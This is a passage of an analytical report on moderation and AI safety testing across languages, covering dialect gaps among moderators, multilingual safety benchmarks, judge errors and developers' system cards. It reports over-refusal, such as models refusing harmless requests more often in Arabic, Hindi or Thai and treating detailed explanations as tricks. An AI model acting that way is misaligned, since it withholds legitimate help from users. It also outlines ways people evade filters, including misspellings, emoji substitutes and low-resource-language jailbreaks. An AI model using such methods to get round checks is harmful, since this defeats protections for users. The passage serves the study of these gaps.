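The interviews with moderators are stronger evidence because the moderators were describing their own work. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, interviewed six current and former moderators of Arabic content. Those who had worked on TikTok and Meta's services said they received posts from any Arab country, regardless of their own dialect. One said most mistakes happened because moderators didn't understand the language. Contractors tested applicants on dialects, but moderators said the test was easy to pass.

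Six people's accounts can establish that contractors worked this way, but not how many decisions were wrong. The accounts also fit BSR's suspicion that Meta had sent Palestinian posts to the wrong reviewers. Even ordinary words can cause confusion. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

A similar problem exists in Kiswahili. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but usually means "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator might mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for an insult. Elswah (2024) found in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* that contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review posts from all of East Africa. Hiring locally spared them from having to arrange visas. Contractors also expected these moderators to review English posts from countries such as the United States and Britain, which left less time for Kiswahili.

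Moderation rules can differ within one language. TikTok let Kenyans post videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. Its Arabic rules allowed videos from Tunisia, but not from the Gulf, to show a woman in short sleeves. Moderators told CDT that they often forgot which rule applied where. Adapting rules to local customs can also restrict people who want to challenge those customs, so closer attention to each country does not always protect users better.

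Some companies translated posts instead of finding reviewers qualified to read the originals. A representative of one company told CDT that the company had sometimes machine-translated Quechua into Spanish for review. Moderators in the Tamil study received posts that software had translated into English, and they weren't told the original language. A reviewer in that position cannot tell when the software has turned a slur into a harmless word, or the reverse.

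Translated rules also left gaps. Former Quechua moderators worked with policies that a company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so no rule clearly covered them and the posts stayed up. Tamil speakers described a similar gap for abuse based on caste, the hereditary social ranking in much of South Asia, because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a ground for hate speech.

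### Mixed languages and attempts to evade moderation

People often combine languages in one post. Tamil speakers may write *super-a-irukku*, an English word with a Tamil ending and verb, to say something is great. Many write Tamil in Latin letters because Tamil keyboards are hard to find. North Africans use "Arabizi", which spells Arabic with Latin letters and numbers, and often add French. Young Kenyans speak Sheng, a fast-changing mixture based on Kiswahili that takes new words from songs and internet jokes.

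Classifiers handle such posts badly because developers have few examples to train them on. Much of the Tamil text available for training comes from government documents and classical literature, which bear little resemblance to Instagram comments. Experts at CDT's round tables also said that Tamil datasets contain too little Sri Lankan Tamil. A company could test a classifier on formal Tamil and publish a high accuracy figure even if the classifier fails on much of what people write.

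Some users make their posts harder to read on purpose. CDT's interviewees described several methods:

- **Changed spelling.** Arabic speakers leave out the dots that distinguish letters, and Tamil speakers add asterisks, insert spaces or reverse the order of letters.
- **Substitutes.** People use a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag, or a classical Tamil word in place of the everyday one.
- **Altered images.** Tamil users blur or crop symbols from Sri Lanka's civil war.
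- **Another language.** Some people post in Quechua what they think a platform would remove in Spanish.

Both people who fear wrongful removal and people who want to abuse others can use these methods. If a company trains its software to recognise dotless Arabic, it may catch more threats but also more harmless posts about Gaza. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that platforms keep retraining their models, so users have to keep inventing new methods. An accuracy figure may therefore go out of date within months.

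The switch to Quechua suggests that some users have noticed a weakness in moderation coverage and rely on it. They could be wrong about why their posts stay up, and the interviews cannot measure how common the practice is. A direct test would compare how platforms moderate equivalent posts in Spanish and Quechua.

When ordinary reporting fails, people look for other ways to reach a platform. A Tanzanian told Elswah that she had repeatedly reported a Facebook account in Swahili that impersonated a relative. Nothing happened for a month, until she emailed an acquaintance at Meta and the account disappeared within two hours. UN investigators in Myanmar had the same experience with a call for murder. Users in the Maghreb also organise mass reporting, in which many people report the same account until the platform removes it. This can stop a real abuser or silence someone who has done nothing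 wrong.

### What one headcount for Arabic hides

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic. X listed 12 moderators for it in 2023, without saying where they came from. If one of the 12 was Moroccan and X assigned posts at random, that person would see one in 12 posts from Morocco. If X then hired 12 Egyptians, it would have twice as many Arabic moderators, but the Moroccan moderator would see only one in 24 posts from Morocco. Users in Morocco might get faster decisions, but from moderators who are less likely to understand their posts.

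Accuracy figures can hide the same gap. Suppose that 90% of a classifier's Arabic removals are in dialects where its precision is 95%, and 10% are in Maghrebi dialects where its precision is 70%. The company would report a precision of 92.5% for Arabic, even though three in ten Maghrebi removals were wrong. These numbers are invented, but a researcher at a social media company told Elswah that models for Moroccan and Algerian Arabic perform worse than those for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official writing.

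These problems also affect the EU's official languages. A reviewer from Brazil and one from Portugal each count as one moderator for Portuguese, though they may know very different slang and politics. BSR also thought Meta's staff knew too little of some small European languages in which antisemitic posts appeared in May 2021.

Elswah recommends that moderators decide only on posts in their own dialect. That would probably reduce misunderstandings, but it would make a sudden rise in cases harder to handle. If Palestinian posts increase tenfold in a week, a company has to choose between a long queue for a few Palestinian reviewers and quicker decisions by Egyptians or Moroccans. Meta's system gives priority to the reviewers most likely to understand a post, but others can still review it. The system depends on software recognising the dialect, which is probably difficult with short posts and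 Arabizi.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, hires moderators from each country where its Kiswahili-speaking users live and has them review posts from their own country. It also relies less on software. The site has about three million users, and Elswah and colleagues are unsure whether a much larger platform could do the same.

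## Tests of AI models in different languages

Outsiders struggle to compare how a platform moderates Spanish and Quechua because they need equivalent posts in both languages. But they can send an AI model the same request in each language and compare the answers within minutes. Researchers have therefore measured language gaps more directly in AI models than on social media, though their results depend on how well they translate the requests and who judges the answers.

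Most safety research still concerns English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese. Low-resource languages, for which developers have little digital text to train on, get even less attention. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) notes that Bengali commonly counts as low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers.

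### How a multilingual test works

Researchers test a model with harmful requests, to see whether it complies when it should decline, and with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, to see whether it refuses too much. Most teams translate their requests from English, but a few have native speakers write them. Researchers send each request to the model, preferably several times because answers vary. People or a second AI model, called a judge, then label the answers. The main result is usually the unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

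The most thorough official test so far was a joint exercise, led by Singapore, by government AI institutes from eight countries and the EU. The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The full set had 699 requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get past the safeguards, but some languages got only part of it. Speakers of each language checked the translations and labelled the answers as acceptable or not. An AI judge also labelled the answers, but the speakers' labels overruled it.

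On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Scores in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English scores. The difference between the two models was thus about as large as the widest gaps between languages. In Kiswahili, the models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

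The gap also depended on the kind of harm. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to get past their safeguards, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 points lower.

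These figures are rough because the institutes mostly ran each test once and had few people to label the answers. An acceptable answer also did not always mean that the safeguards had worked. French reviewers found answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. One model answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score is weak evidence of how safely it writes Cantonese. In Farsi, answers often avoided the harmful part of a request or disagreed only mildly with a harmful belief that the English answer had rejected outright. The institutes counted both kinds of answer as acceptable.

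Most other tests would also miss that last difference. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing tests for treating safety as a choice between refusing and complying, which leaves out cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. It also warns that in languages a model knows poorly, judges may confuse bad grammar with unsafe behaviour.

### When the judge makes mistakes

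A test with thousands of answers in ten languages is expensive to label by hand, so most researchers rely on an AI judge. The judge may itself work less well in some languages, which distorts the comparison:

reported unsafe rate = true rate × share of unsafe answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

The table applies this to three imaginary languages.

| | True unsafe rate | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Reported unsafe rate |
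|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 4% | 95% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Language B | 4% | 70% | 3% | 5.7% |
| Language C | 6% | 60% | 1% | 4.5% |

The model is equally safe in languages A and B, but the results make it look about a fifth worse in B. About half of the answers the judge flags in B are false alarms. In language C, the model gives unsafe answers 50% more often than in A, yet it appears safest in C.

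Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the judge errs in each language:

true rate = (reported rate − share of safe answers wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of unsafe answers caught − share of safe answers wrongly flagged)

To find those two shares, people who read the language have to label a sample of answers that includes enough unsafe ones. A test of a model's safety in Telugu therefore needs Telugu readers for the same reason a platform needs them to measure recall.

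The joint exercise shows how large these errors can be. The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. The Japanese figure is larger than the typical gap between English and another language. The French figure is unclear because the overview gives 8.3%, but the French team found disagreement on acceptability in 3% of cases and on refusals in 8% of cases in some tests.

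The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Farsi, where a flat refusal can seem rude, it often failed to recognise refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It also accepted a story in English but rejected a Farsi one with the same plot whose hero had an Afghan name instead of a Western one. Because Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their main results, these mistakes do not explain the gaps they found. In a fully automated test, the same mistakes could have created or hidden such gaps.

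Like a classifier's accuracy, a judge's rate of agreement with humans can be high even if the judge misses every unsafe answer. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found good agreement between their judge, GPT-5.2, and two human reviewers (kappa of 0.80 to 0.83), but they checked only 30 answers per language. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the reviewers used Google Translate for the other languages. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge misses more unsafe answers in Javanese than in Italian.

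Errors add up when a test compares many languages at once. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, put 500 requests to ten models in each of 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o label the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8% of requests got the same label in all 12 languages, but a fairly modest inconsistency could produce this result. If the label in each language differed from a request's usual label 16% of the time, independently of the other languages, all 12 labels would match for about 12% of requests (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12).

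Some of those differences must come from the judge, whose kappa with human reviewers was about 0.64. The human reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.67, so the categories were probably hard to apply. A second judge can help with random mistakes. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 mostly European languages, had two models label each answer and a third settle disagreements. This method works less well if all three models are weak in the same language.

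### Why safety training carries over only partly

A model first learns many languages by training on an enormous collection of text. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in English. Some of its effect carries over to other languages because models represent similar ideas in similar ways across languages. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse other kinds, which suggests that a shared mechanism handles most refusals. A Swahili request can trigger this mechanism even if the safety training included no Swahili, but it may do so less reliably than an English one if the model represents it less precisely.

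*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three small open models favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same question in six languages. The preference was much weaker in lower-resource languages, and models with a weaker preference tended to give more harmful answers. When the preference is weak, chance or a small change in wording can produce an unsafe answer. This fits another result from Zhang and colleagues, who asked each question ten times and found that models were more likely to give a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in low-resource languages. A test that asks each question once is therefore least reliable in those languages.

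*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that training a model on translated safety examples reduced harmful answers when the examples were in high-resource languages, but had little or no effect when they were in low-resource languages. The model may have been too weak in those languages to learn much from the examples. Newer models are stronger in them, so the same training might work better today.

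According to Yong and colleagues, training a model to avoid toxic language transfers across languages more easily than training it to refuse harmful requests. This may be because many insults have close equivalents in other languages, while recognising a harmful request often requires understanding the whole text and its purpose.

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from school testing, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. They modelled the chance of a safe answer as

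chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of that request in that language. The factor α measures how well the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A negative δ means the model is less safe in that language than in English. A large τ means many models fail on the same request in the same language, which could point to a bad translation or an idea that does not carry over.

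After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share in the other seven languages was between 17% and 27%. The largest problems mostly involved theft, property crime and weapons, and fewer involved abstract subjects such as discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. This sample is too small to show how much such mismatches matter overall.

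Companies also put less work into other languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Cohere, describes large gaps in ability and safety outside a handful of dominant languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* adds that safety work on other languages often comes later and uses translated data, with fewer people to rate answers and less human testing.

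### Whether the gap has narrowed

The first tests found large safety gaps between languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared four widely used models in ten languages and found more unsafe answers outside English. Another early test set, MultiJail, showed about three times as many harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to Mustafa and Wu. In late 2023, researchers got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by using low-resource languages.

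Zhang and colleagues reused MultiJail's 315 requests to test newer models in ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. They collected 1.9 million answers from 61 combinations of models and settings for how random the answers are.

| Model family | Unsafe rate, all ten languages |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% |
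| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% |

English had the highest unsafe rate of any language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok's misunderstandings of the Bengali requests accounted for very little of the difference. Many GPT models, however, had their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese.

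Grok's results show that a small or reversed gap can result from poor protection in English rather than good protection in other languages. The lower rates since 2023 may also exaggerate progress, because MultiJail has been public for three years and developers could have trained their models on its requests or similar ones.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of that problem by using newly written requests. It tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese with 2,680 requests, scoring a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. It compares English with the average for all four languages, which understates the gap because English is part of that average. The table therefore leaves English out of the average.

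| Model | English | Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | +0.04 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in all four languages, but only because the companies' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. The filters evidently work in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The test included only harmful requests, so it did not measure how many harmless ones the filters would block. Among the other 12 models, the average difference between languages was about 0.04, far smaller than the differences between companies.

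Small open models still show a clear gap between English and other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 requests (9.3%) in five other languages. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. A small AI model labelled the answers, and nobody checked its labels. If it wrongly flagged 3% of safe answers in the other languages, about ten of the 35 would be false alarms, but a gap would remain. *A Translational Note* describes the drop from GPT-4's 79% as consistent with two years of progress, but the two tests used different models and requests, so comparing them provides little evidence about the trend.

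For the leading companies' models, the gap has probably narrowed to a few percentage points in major languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese, with exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also seems to have narrowed in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, but less evenly, and some models still do worst in those languages. Hardly anyone has tested the models in Quechua and most other indigenous languages of the Americas, the languages of Central Asia and many African languages, so the gap there is unknown. None of these studies covers the models released in the autumn of 2026.

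Other reports are more pessimistic. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* cites a six-country test with African languages, in which English-centred tests overestimated model safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, also warns that safety training can weaken in low-resource languages and when users mix languages. These accounts do not necessarily conflict with the better results, since a model can improve on translated test questions and still fail on the questions people in Kenya or Nigeria actually ask.

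Averages can hide such failures too. If a model's unsafe rate is 2% in nine languages and 22% in the tenth, its average is only 4%. Yong and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst result as well as the average.

### The cost in helpfulness

A model could get a low rate of unsafe answers in Thai by refusing every difficult question. *LinguaSafe*, a test set that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, found a milder version of this in Claude, which gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous.

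Over-refusal is hard to compare across languages because a model may give poor answers in Thai simply because it knows little Thai. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, got around this by comparing four open models with versions of the same models that had lost most of their safety behaviour. If both versions know equally little Thai, a difference between their answers should come from the safety training. The researchers used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful of each pair of answers. They defined the cost of safety training as

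cost in a language = share of comparisons in which the version without safety training is more helpful

extra cost = cost in that language − cost in English

If the version without safety training won 50% of comparisons in English and 58% in Korean, the loss of helpfulness from safety training would be 8 percentage points greater for Korean users. Across the four models, users of Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai generally lost more helpfulness than English speakers. Many also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Chinese users got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness with most models. Qwen3 users lost little helpfulness in some languages, apparently because the model's safety training often had no effect there.

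Refusals explained most of the loss only for the requests that sounded most dangerous. For the others, the models answered about as often as the versions without safety training, but with less detail and less practical advice. A test that counts only refusals would miss this difference. The results are limited because GPT-4o translated the requests, an AI judge chose the winners, and removing safety behaviour from a model can change its other abilities. Yoon and colleagues checked for changes in other abilities and also repeated the safety training from scratch.

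### Safeguard classifiers

The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show how much a company's filters can matter. But a classifier that works in one language can fail almost completely in another. *RabakBench*, another test set in Mustafa and Wu's review, tested 13 commercial and open classifiers on the languages of Singapore. It reported results as F1, a combination of precision and recall:

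F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The open classifier WildGuard scored 78.9% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3% on Tamil. If everything it flagged in Tamil was harmful, it caught only about 1% of the harmful text. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. A company in Singapore that tested either product only on Singlish might wrongly think all its customers were protected.

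Some filters fail in the opposite direction, by blocking harmless requests. One type blocks text to which the underlying model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. In a test that Mustafa and Wu cite, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless requests in Bengali and 97.9% of those that mixed languages. A chatbot with this filter would be almost useless to people writing in Bengali, but its rate of unsafe responses in that language would look excellent.

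Newer classifiers aim to cover more languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 13 high-resource languages and meant to work in 100 by relying on similarities between related languages. Its results in the other 87 depend on how well the training transfers, and safety training has often transferred poorly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports missed harm and false alarms separately for each language, much as the DSA asks platforms to report recall and precision. The smallest HaloGuard model had an F1 of 86.1% on an outside multilingual test. However, both the classifier and the test use multilingual examples translated from English, so the score is a weaker measure of how well the model handles slang, mixed languages or local insults.

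### Translated tests and local harms

Translation makes languages easy to compare, but it also introduces errors. Zhang and colleagues had 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked by native speakers, who found notable problems in 11%. Six severe mistranslations probably distorted the results, and at least one turned a crime into something harmless. The judge also rated 45 of the 315 original requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so a model may get a worse safety score for answering one of them helpfully.

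*LinguaSafe* used software and human editors to reduce the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. But even a correct translation may not test the same thing as the original. In the joint exercise, Canadian reviewers labelled Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants to Canada in mind. Some requests about breaking copyright no longer made sense because the copyright on the works had expired in Canada.

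People also rarely write the way translators do. *IndoSafety*, a test set for Indonesia, found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave many more unsafe answers in everyday Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) makes the same point about mixed languages, such as Hindi with English, which are common in daily use but rare in tests.

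Some harms are missing from translated tests because they hardly exist in the culture that produced the English version. *IndoSafety* has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, that standard lists of harms leave out. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on *FLAMES*, a test written in Chinese around Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese tests. *FLAMES* also used trickier requests, so culture probably explains only part of the difference.

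*IndicSafe* includes requests on caste, religion and South Asian politics. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote these in English, using knowledge of the region, and native speakers translated them. Across all ten models, 18.7% of answers were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. Many of the refusals were probably correct, since only a quarter of the requests were clearly harmless. Results varied widely between models. Grok-3 gave safe answers 84% of the time, while Qwen1.5-7B, a small older model, gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time. *IndicSafe* does not report a comparable unsafe rate for English, so its results cannot show how far South Asian languages lag behind it.

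Few tests combine local knowledge with the other features a useful test needs. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety test sets and found that seven focused mainly on low-resource languages, five systematically measured over-refusal, and 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages. These counts are approximate because one researcher did most of the scoring, and a second who independently scored a sample agreed only 51% of the time.

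The expense and labor of building tests partly explain these gaps. *AfriHate*, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Professionals earned $19 to $54 an hour adapting the text for *RTP-LX*, a test of toxic language in 28 languages. Using local writers does not guarantee a representative test. About two thirds of the 110 people who wrote requests for the Arabic test *AraSafe* came from Egypt.

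Locally written tests are also harder to compare across languages. If a model fails on 10% of Bengali questions about local customs and 5% of Thai ones, the Bengali questions may simply be harder. Researchers need translated sets to check whether a model treats the same request differently in two languages, and local sets to check whether it handles what worries people in one place. Zhang and colleagues know of no test set written by native speakers that also allows fair comparison between languages.

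## What AI developers disclose about languages

AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, safety tests and known problems. Developers can test a model without the filters added to the finished product, so they can report results that outsiders cannot obtain. They also decide which languages to test and how to present the results. These decisions vary considerably across the system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, and even among cards from the same company.

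### Which languages the system cards cover

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, in what it called an abridged evaluation. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 in seven languages and published a separate result for each. It used the same seven for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same seven languages but gives only their combined result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention the languages of the requests in its descriptions of the main safety tests.

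| Model | Date of card | Languages in the basic safety tests | Results by language | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | English | English only | Tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Yes, for each language | 0.68% overall, 0.35–1.09% by language |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The same seven | "Minimal differences" | 0.06% overall |
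| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | The same seven | No, combined only | 0–0.34% overall |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not stated | No, by type of harm | Shown in a chart |

OpenAI built its main test from difficult conversations people had with its earlier models. The conversations are probably in many languages, so OpenAI could presumably sort the results by language. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was at least as safe as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety evaluations, and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Someone who uses the model in Thai cannot tell from this whether it improved in Thai.

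Neither company names the judge it used in these basic tests or gives the judge's error rate in each language. For the joint government test, Vij and colleagues published how often their AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in different languages. Without similar figures from developers, readers cannot rule out that a difference in results between two languages comes partly from the judge.

The cards also contain little about the people who do safety work. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke harmful behaviour, but its description of this work does not include how many there are or which languages they speak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which is about a separate risk report, reports that about 50,000 people have access to the company's human feedback platforms.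 Like a platform's total number of moderators, this figure is hard to interpret because it does not show how many of them can judge an answer in Hindi.

Anthropic describes the methods and results of outside testers who tried to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, but does not mention which languages they used. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700. Neither found a general way around the safeguards, but if they worked only in English, that result is little evidence of how the safeguards handle requests in Korean.

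### Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6

The card for Opus 4.6 breaks results down by language. Anthropic wrote requests on 15 sensitive topics, some clearly harmful and some harmless, and ran them in all seven languages. It published the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response and the share of harmless requests that the model refused. The table instead gives the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response, so that lower is better in every column. It also includes the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 for comparison.

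| Language | Opus 4.6: unsafe rate | Opus 4.6: over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5: unsafe rate | Sonnet 4.5: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Mandarin | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |

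English was Sonnet 4.5's safest language but Opus 4.6's least safe. Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers about seven times as often in English as in Arabic, but refused harmless requests three times as often in Arabic as in English. A judge that overlooked unsafe Arabic answers could explain the first difference but not the second. Together, the two differences suggest the model really was more cautious in Arabic. Anthropic similarly thought the refusals showed a slightly different balance of caution between languages.

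All these rates are low, and Anthropic left out the margins of error for individual languages. The margins on the combined rates suggest that each test included roughly 50,000 answers, or about 7,000 per language. With that many answers, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between English and Arabic, though repeated answers to the same request are not fully independent.

Another Anthropic study found that Claude's tone and willingness to challenge users also vary by language. According to The Decoder, its answers were warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, while in English and Russian it more often questioned assumptions and corrected details. Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests most often in Hindi and Arabic and least often in English and Russian. The overlap may be a coincidence, but a model that is warmer and less critical in Hindi could be more likely to go along with a user's dangerous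 belief.

The basic tests were also fairly easy. Anthropic called them nearly saturated, meaning its models scored so close to perfect that the tests could barely distinguish between them. It therefore generated 140,000 harder requests, compared with 6,000 handwritten ones in the basic set. The purpose of some harmful requests was better hidden, and some harmless requests included long explanations of why the user wanted to know.

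Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harder harmless requests, compared with 0.04% of the basic ones in English. It tended to treat a detailed explanation, such as a medical student's account of a hospital placement, as a possible trick. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so Sonnet 4.5's refusal rates of 0.14% or less on basic requests in the other six languages are weak evidence that it handled harder ones well in those languages. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the harder harmless requests.

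### What the combined figures can hide

By September 2026, Anthropic had replaced the separate results with one figure for all seven languages. How much information this removes depends on how good the combined result is. In February, the combined rate matched the simple average of the seven languages, so each language had the same weight. If Anthropic still calculates it that way, the combined rate sets an upper limit for any single language:

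highest possible rate in one language = number of languages × combined rate

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on its chatbot, claude.ai, and through the interface that other companies use to build products. The claude.ai tests included a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) with guidance on handling sensitive requests, and the other tests had no system prompt. Anthropic switched off its other production safeguards for both sets of tests.

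| Result | Combined rate | Highest possible rate in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, unsafe answers | 0.36% | 2.5% |
| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, unsafe answers | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, over-refusal | 0.34% | 2.4% |
| Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, unsafe answers | 5.33% | 37% |
| Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, over-refusal | 0% | about 0% |

For most of these results, a reader loses little by seeing only the average across languages. Even if every failure on claude.ai had occurred in one language, the model would have answered about 97% of harmful requests safely in that language. The average unsafe rate without a system prompt is much less informative about individual languages. The same average would result from rates of 3% in six languages and 19% in the seventh. It would also result from a rate of 37% in one language and no failures in the other six, though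 that is very unlikely.

Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's decline to requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to give a dose for an injection but then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic says it grades strictly and that many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use. This explanation doesn't show whether the decline was equally large in every language.

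The margin of error on the 5.33% is more than four times as wide as the margin for the previous model, Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic calculated both margins in the usual way, the Fable 5.1 figure may be based on only about 500 answers per language. Separate results for each language would then have been less precise than in February, but precise enough to distinguish 3% from 19%.

### More languages in ability tests than in safety tests

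Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual, says it usually replies in the user's language and warns that its answer quality varies by language. Anthropic's main multilingual ability test covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. A second test covers English and ten Indian languages, where it averaged 93.0%. Of those ten, only Hindi is among the seven languages in the safety test.

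The seven languages also include only two of the EU's 24 official ones, English and French. A regulator in Spain, Germany or Poland would find no figure for how often Fable 5.1 gives unsafe answers in the national language, not even a combined figure that includes it. Meta's overturn rates for Facebook were flawed, but they covered all 24 official languages.

OpenAI also promotes its models in more languages than it reports safety results for. It published a model's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, in languages including Filipino, Thai and Japanese. Translating an announcement is a much smaller commitment than testing a safeguard, but it shows that OpenAI expects people who read those languages to use the model.

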